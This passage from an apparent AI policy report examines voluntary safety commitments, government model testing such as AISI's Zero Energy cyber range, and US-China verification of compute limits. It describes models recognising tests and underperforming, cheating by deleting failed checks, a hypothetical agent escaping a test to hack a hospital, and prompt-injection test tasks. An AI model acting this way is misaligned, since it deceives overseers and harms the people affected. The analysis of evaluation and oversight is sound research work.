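The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. If each company's promise depends on what the others do, one careless company can release all of them from their promises.

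The best evidence that voluntary commitments do change what companies do is OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, at which the company's framework requires safeguards even during development.

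OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause delayed research, and the company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A voluntary commitment has some value if it leads a company to accept such delays and expenses.

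But OpenAI also gave the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened only weeks earlier, as a reason for slowing down. It's impossible to know whether the threshold alone would have been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and when training could resume.

### What the scorecards measured

The White House obtained an earlier set of eight promises from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies signed over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises.

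The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The wide gap between companies that made the same promises suggests that a company's priorities and business affect what it does more than signing does.

Companies did best on commitments that served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. They did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

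A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its models well but keeps the details secret would still have scored zero. High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies didn't make such models and mostly passed by default. The other half averaged 84%.

The newest large scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

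The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and chose the experts, so the companies' ranking is probably more informative than their grades. The experts also had to rely on public documents and a survey that four of the companies didn't answer. The July incidents, which happened after the experts had finished collecting evidence, involved the two companies with the highest scores, so a good grade for safety practices doesn't mean that a company's models are under control.

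### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report voluntarily under the G7's Hiroshima Process by answering a questionnaire on seven areas of their work, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

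The common format makes it easier to compare companies, but the questions cover general practices and each company writes its own answers. A company can describe a careful testing process without publishing the results for a particular model, its near misses or the times managers overruled the safety team. Governments need this information most to judge whether the process works.

OpenAI had filed a report, but in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey it said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California law already required it to report some kinds of incident.

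Companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed its agreement to exchange warnings about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it didn't specify which companies had shared what.

### Late access and early fixes

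Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. Three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access improved later that year, but in September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute at the White House's request.

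Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff had widely used a model before outside testers finished evaluating it.

Governments can also learn of AI incidents months after they happen. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government heard only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal in June.

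Companies have cooperated more with the American government, but it's debatable how voluntary this was. In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models. In June OpenAI agreed to limit a release at the administration's request. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A company has good reason to agree to requests from a government that could ban its product, and the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Britain has no such legal power, so it can't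 expect the same response.

Voluntary testing has still produced results, including the dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit to the British institute. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned the filters to address the underlying weakness. The company said it had given the testers early versions of its safeguards as well as finished ones, so they could find faults while the safeguards were still easy to change. This is Anthropic's own account, but it describes the kind of help Britain hopes to offer.

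### What the promises caused

The Seoul commitments can't explain why the leading companies have safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic believes its policy of September 2023 encouraged the other two to follow within a few months. OpenAI published its framework that December, but Google DeepMind didn't publish one until May 2024, a few days before the summit, so the approaching summit may have influenced it as well.

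The commitments probably caused some of the other nine frameworks, since several companies published just before the deadline. A comparison within the Future of Life Institute's index of nine companies seems to support this. Five of the seven that signed at Seoul have a framework, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign, have none. But companies that already planned to write a framework had more reason to sign, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

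It is harder to show that a framework changed how a company builds its models. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it began using them in May 2025. If so, the promise worked because it specified what the company had to do once its models became more capable, and because the burden was manageable. But Anthropic made that promise on its own initiative, so it is better evidence that precise promises work than that summits do.

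Since 2025, laws have made the effect of voluntary commitments harder to isolate, so companies' disclosures since then cannot all be credited to the Seoul commitments. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California and EU requirements.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that the promises made those laws possible. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Legislators could point to companies already doing much of what the laws would require. This may be the commitments' largest effect, but it helps Britain's case only if a law eventually follows.

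Turning promises into law can also make them vaguer. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it's still unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a framework that is hard to violate. Regulators can limit this problem by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, as the EU's Code does.

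### What evidence would settle the question

The British institute could measure the effect of outside testing with a fairly simple experiment. Before each test, the developer would give a third party a sealed list of the faults it had already found. After the test, the third party would compare that list with the institute's findings and publish only the totals. Suppose the institute found 50 serious faults across 20 models, and the developers had already listed 40 of them. If they fixed eight of the other ten before release, outside testing would have produced eight fixes that the developers might not have made alone. A count of vulnerabilities can't show this because it doesn't separate new faults from those the developers already knew about.

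Promises to stop are harder to test, because most companies have not yet faced a clear case. The strongest evidence that such promises work would be a company holding back a profitable model because of its own threshold, while a rival was ahead and no recent scandal, law or government request was pushing it to stop. Internal records showing that managers released a model they knew had crossed a threshold would be strong evidence that the promises don't work. Whistleblowers could reveal such records, and the EU's AI Office can demand them.

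The AI Office may also be able to compare the effects of voluntary commitments and legal requirements. Mistral has not published a safety framework since it signed the Seoul commitments, but under the EU's Code it must give the AI Office one if its models pose systemic risk. If Mistral has met the legal deadline after missing the voluntary one, that would be evidence for the EU's approach of legal requirements, at least for a company that cares about its home market.

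## Can governments measure the same risk in the same way?

Company safety thresholds and legal limits both depend on test results, and two competent institutes can test the same model and get different scores. If a British institute finds a model dangerous and a Japanese institute finds it safe, a shared standard won't lead to the same decision in both countries. Ten governments have worked on this problem together since 2024. They now understand fairly well why scores differ, but they have agreed on methods only for the simpler tests.

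### The evaluation network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and all ten still belong. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

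CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the network's mandate changed along with its name. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The Trump administration probably found a measurement network easier to belong to, because measuring what a model can do doesn't commit anyone to restricting it. The network also began to address a different audience, writing its newest guidance for outside testers who help businesses and governments decide whether to adopt AI.

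### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public tests because they mainly wanted to compare their methods.

One test used school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that runs out of space before it reaches the answer looks worse at maths than it is. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

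The scores for reading comprehension were further apart, and debugging couldn't explain the gap. The test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and had spent longer improving their instructions to the model. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. None of the three scores was wrong, but to get the same result, the institutes would have had to agree on how hard a tester should try to bring out a model's best performance.

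The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested AI models in different languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards held varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes used another AI model to grade the answers, but its reliability also varied, so people had to check the grades. Translation also introduced errors, because a request that is plainly criminal in English can sound harmless or odd when translated word for word.

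In its third exercise, the network moved on to testing agents. It published the first results in July 2025 and the full report in January 2026. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail. Two models attempted 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, it had to ignore the instruction and still do what the user had asked. An agent that refused the whole task failed, so a very cautious model could score badly, although another institute could reasonably have counted the refusal as safe.

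Two more models graded the agents, and people then checked the grades. One of these two models officially supported only English. Seah and colleagues treat the scores as less important than the lessons about method, which is sensible because the scores depended on many choices, including which parts of a tool's code to translate.

Britain led the cyber part of the exercise. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report separately analyzes prompt changes and bugs in the test machines.

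The ten members don't contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. If a Kenyan minister doubted a result, Kenya's institute might have to ask Singapore to repeat the test.

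The United States helped lead the first exercise but took no part in the third. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it among the participants in the second. Adan and colleagues counted only three published exercises as of November 2026, so the network had published no new one for more than a year while the models changed a great deal.

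### What the institutes have agreed on

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance on good practice when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), members agreed that testers comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the instructions to find out the most each model can do. Testers should also record the settings, the number of attempts, the grader and whether the safeguards were on.

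A test's result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. In tests that AISI reported earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If attempts are independent and a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. An institute that reported only whether a model ever succeeded in ten attempts would probably give both models the same result, although one succeeded twice as often.

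Differences in computing budgets can also lead institutes to measure the same risk differently. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by AISI researchers, compared seven models and found that they got further as the computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. A richer institute may therefore find a danger that a poorer one misses. Results can also differ between versions of a model with the same name, because developers keep training their models. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed an attack that no model AISI had previously tried had completed.

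The guidance leaves out most of the tests that governments care about in a crisis. It doesn't cover attempts to get round safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or how to interpret test results. It also doesn't cover agents in any depth, but the members plan to work on them next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

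Secrecy will make it harder for governments to measure the same risk in the same way. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard. Without those details, other governments may be unable to repeat the most important tests.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far on 1 December 2026, and they show how much a model's performance depends on the test conditions. The test used a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. This one, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI deliberately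 left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Each model started on a computer that could reach the company's network but had no login for it. The model's goal was to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI told it nothing about how to do this (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

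| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence that the model succeeds reliably on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But a government that wants to know whether the result applies to its own networks has to look at how AISI set up the test.

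AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This is the right test for a government that fears spies will steal the model or expects an open-weight model to match it within months. A government that wants to know what an ordinary customer could do needs a second test with the safeguards on. The public version also differs from the one AISI tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber work, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

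The simulated company had automatic protection software but no defenders, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, and a good security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out in that time. A finance ministry with staff watching its network all night therefore can't conclude from this test that the model would get in, though a small hospital with nobody on duty has more reason to worry.

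AISI had also misconfigured a router, so the models could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems directly. They were meant to break into the outward-facing computers first. AISI concluded that the models had in effect started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network once they are partly inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI will test the two abilities separately in the next version.

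Other features of the test make its results hard to generalise. AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons, which probably helped the models. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The models might have done even better with a bigger budget, better tools or a skilled hacker to guide them, and AISI calls the result "a floor".

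The security company Irregular had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be correct, since the two testers used different targets and AISI's router error gave the models some help.

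OpenAI says a model can reach its "Critical" cyber threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. A lot depends on the word "hardened", which roughly means that the owner has closed off the usual weaknesses. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. A government that relied on Irregular's test alone might have been less sure about that rating for GPT-6 Astra. An international limit that used the word "hardened" without defining it would lead to the same dispute, with much more at stake.

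### When a model recognises a test

A model can't fake a break-in, so a success in Zero Energy proves that it had the ability under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. In principle, a model could also recognise the test and fail on purpose, although there is no evidence that Sol did.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem when the tests measure how it behaves, such as whether it deceives its users or resists being shut down. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of one institute's tests, that institute will record misbehaviour in 2% of its runs. If it recognises only 20% of another institute's tests because they are more realistic, that institute will record 8%. The results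 would differ by a factor of four even if both institutes used identical scoring, and both would underestimate how often users will encounter misbehaviour.

NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. But it warns that a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and measuring this is an unsolved research problem. Models also sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or deleting a check that they have failed. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the full record of a run, and prevent some by cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it.

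Results are easiest to compare when every institute runs the same tests, but the more people use a test, the more likely it is to end up in developers' training data. The next model may then recognise the test or repeat memorised answers. Institutes could reduce this risk by keeping a common set of tests secret and replacing it often, but that would cost money and require them to trust each other.

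### The International AI Safety Report

Besides comparing tests, governments need a shared view of what the research shows. The *International AI Safety Report* is their main attempt to get one. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 independent experts contribute to it, and AISI provides its secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN's Scientific Panel now also provides such a view.

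Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the AI report, but the writers decide what to publish. This is looser than the process for climate science, where governments approve the summary of each major UN assessment line by line. The writers can work faster and be blunter, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

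In the International AI Safety Report 2026, experts agreed that AI had improved quickly in mathematics, programming and working independently, though it still failed at some apparently simple tasks. They also agreed that safeguards were improving but that people could still get round them. The report identified an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

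Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, how fast it will improve by 2030, and how it will affect jobs. Economists can settle some of the argument about jobs by collecting better data. The disagreement about loss of control is harder to resolve because it partly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Experts who expect such systems soon will want governments to prepare before the evidence is complete.

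A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. When the second edition appeared in February, no model had completed The Last Ones. One had by April, and by December two models had completed a much harder range. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its own forecasts this year. Shorter updates between editions help, but a minister who relied on the February edition would have seriously underestimated the cyber risk by the end of the year.

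### Do shared measurements lead to shared limits?

The shared science has so far led to few common policies. The two editions of the report came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither summit set limits on models. The July incidents did more than either edition to turn governments' attention back to AI safety.

Effects are easier to find within a single jurisdiction, where authorities can act without another government's consent. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to show that their tests measure what they are supposed to, that the results hold outside the test, and that others could reproduce them. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their risks.

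Sceptics argue that governments disagree mainly about how much risk to accept, and that better measurements won't change this. In 2014, for example, Scotland cut its drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while England kept its limit at 80. Both countries measured alcohol in the same way and had access to the same research on accidents. Similarly, two ministers could agree that an AI model can take over a hardened network for $168, but one might want to keep it off the market, while the other might want to give it to their country's cyber defenders before a rival builds something similar.

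Work on measurement can also become an excuse for delay, since there is always another method to improve. The network's decision to leave interpretation out of its guidance fits the sceptics' case, because even if ten institutes produced the same score, a government couldn't use the guidance to judge whether that score was too high.

No government can enforce a limit without measurement, though the sceptics are right that measurement won't settle what the limit should be. Scottish police could not enforce the 50-milligram drink-drive limit if they had to judge drivers by how they walked. Suppose countries agreed to ban the release of any model that can break into a hardened network, but not on how to test for it. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a developer that tests it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. A government that tests it ten times will almost certainly see it succeed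 at least once. Each could accuse the other of bad faith, and the agreement would give them no way to settle the dispute. The Paris Call's promise of a common evaluation framework is therefore useful.

France's institute advises testers with few resources to establish first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The network could help with both problems by doing the same before its next joint exercise on agents. Each government would write down what result would lead it to ask for a release to be delayed. Their answers would probably differ, but they would at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

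## Can an agreement work without the United States and China, and could it be checked?

Governments can only test the models they know about. A state that agrees to limit frontier AI also wants some assurance that its rivals aren't secretly training a model beyond the limit. At present, only the United States and China have companies that could plausibly train one. An agreement without them would be easier to reach, but it would restrain very few of the most advanced developers.

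### Who has the capability

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and their closest competitors, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are Chinese. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither builds models as capable as the best American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it.

Computing power is just as concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and some operators keep their machines secret, so the true shares could differ.

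Export controls hold China back, but China is also turning down chips it could buy. The most advanced Nvidia chip available to it under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is ordering so few because it wants to develop its own chips, which he considers "many years behind". If he is right about the motive, China has accepted slower progress now so that it can depend less on America later.

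The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. AISI found that two open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The lag behind the best American models is longer, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

A limit adopted only by America and its allies might therefore gain them about half a year. A limit that applied only to Chinese companies wouldn't affect the leading companies. An agreement between only America and China would cover nearly all of the most capable models, at least until companies elsewhere caught up.

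### When it pays to keep an agreement

Even if both countries wanted a limit, each would worry that the other might cheat. Suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more unit by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if neither had raced.

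Now suppose they agree to restrain their companies and can check on each other. If A races anyway, B detects it with probability *p* and starts racing too, which leaves A with 2. With probability 1 − *p*, B doesn't notice and A gets 4. A expects 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, from cheating and 3 from keeping the agreement. A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if *p* is at least one half. B's threat to race is believable because, once A is racing, B gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

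This is fairly encouraging, since inspectors who miss 40% of violations would still be good enough. But the example leaves out several things that make the task harder:

- Detection takes time. If B notices only after A has raced for a fraction *d* of the period, A gets 4 until then and 2 afterwards. Restraint then pays only if *p*(1 − *d*) is at least one half. If B needs a quarter of the period to notice, *p* must be at least two thirds. If B needs more than half of it, even certain detection isn't enough.
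- Inspectors make mistakes. If B wrongly accuses an honest A with probability *q*, and both then race, honesty is worth only 3 − *q*. The required *p* rises to (1 + *q*)/2, or 60% when *q* is 20%.
- One state may expect more from winning. If A thinks that racing alone is worth 5, *p* must be at least two thirds.

The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker, though a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge. It leaves out third countries that might race while the other two hold back. A system that only just deters cheating may not persuade a cautious government to sign, because its payoff is 1 if it has misjudged its rival.

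### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After two summits, the United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they haven't agreed to limit any model.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in Beijing in May. Stan reported that they signed nothing and that, according to the US trade representative, export controls on chips didn't come up. But they agreed to start a new round of talks, Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could show Washington how far China's AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. Chinese officials can learn the same things about American AI, so each side has a reason to attend even if it expects no agreement.

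Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described the dialogue as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. It was the first on AI in that setting, but officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Including AI in the trade talks gives it the attention of very senior people, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

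Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump was much less keen in public. On 24 September, before he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

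The next night, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, with the next exchange set "by November 2026" in the American one and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference is trivial in itself, but it would matter more if the two versions also differed on what counts as an incident, which Berkowitz noted neither side had made clear.

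If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message identifying the agent and explaining how to block it could prevent this, if somebody in Beijing received and believed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments haven't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel would also help only if people answered it. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

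#### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as pending.

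Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, but mentioned no session of the dialogue. AsiaOne's account of a television interview Bessent gave the next day doesn't mention one either. Officials may have met privately, but neither account reports any result from such a meeting.

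Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". He didn't explain which actions count as major, and Xinhua reported only Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control. Even if both governments understand the agreement as Bessent does, neither could easily check whether the other was complying. An inspector might see a person at the controls, but a later software update could let the system act alone.

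Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Roytburg described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. A more ambitious bargain could offer China chips in return for admitting inspectors. But Chinese customs has been turning away chips that Washington had already approved, so Beijing may not value the offer much.

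### How a state could check compliance

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they would have to choose among several ways of checking it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to check large-scale AI development. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people. Many of the devices didn't exist yet or hadn't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

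| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Missing chips; some undeclared clusters | Chips that were never registered; what the chips are doing | Companies keep partial records, but there is no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared hardware; changes to the network | Small or hidden sites; often the purpose of a computation | Inspectors could count chips now, but tools for checking computations need more work |
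| Evaluators inside companies | Dangerous abilities; skipped tests; unreported accidents | Projects elsewhere; anything that staff successfully hide | Possible now with consent or a law |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Projects with few or frightened staff | Some countries have channels |
| National intelligence | Construction, power use, purchases and communications | Small projects; changes to software | In use, but hard to share |

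#### Counting chips

A few companies design most of the advanced AI chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes a large share of them. Manufacturers could record each chip's identity number in a register at the factory. Owners would then report where they keep their chips and whom they sell them to, and inspectors would ask to see a random selection. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its chips, a check of 300 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. The same holds whether the owner has 50,000 chips or 500,000, so inspectors wouldn't have to check more chips as the industry grows.

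Inspectors could check where some chips are without travelling. A computer at a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the secret key inside it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

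None of this helps with chips that never enter the register. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows that the scale of smuggling is very uncertain. China also makes its own chips, so it would have to open its factories as well as its data centres to inspectors. And a register might show that a chip is in Malaysia without showing that a company in Shanghai is renting it.

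A hidden cluster has to be fairly large to be useful. If 10,000 chips can reach the EU's computing threshold in about a month, 1,000 unregistered ones would need about nine and a half months. Frontier models use far more computing power than the threshold, which makes them harder to train in secret. But developers need less computing power each year to achieve the same ability, so small clusters are becoming more useful.

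#### Looking inside data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 modern AI chips can use around 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. On-site inspectors could count the chips, seal the cabinets and compare the power bills with what the owner declared.

Knowing what the computers are doing is much harder. Chips are busy both when they train a model and when they answer customers' questions, but thousands of chips training a model together usually have to exchange much more data. Inspectors could therefore put devices on the network cables to record or restrict traffic between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes this method less reliable, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

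*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests a more direct check. Chips would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. A developer that had trained a different model would struggle to produce a matching record.

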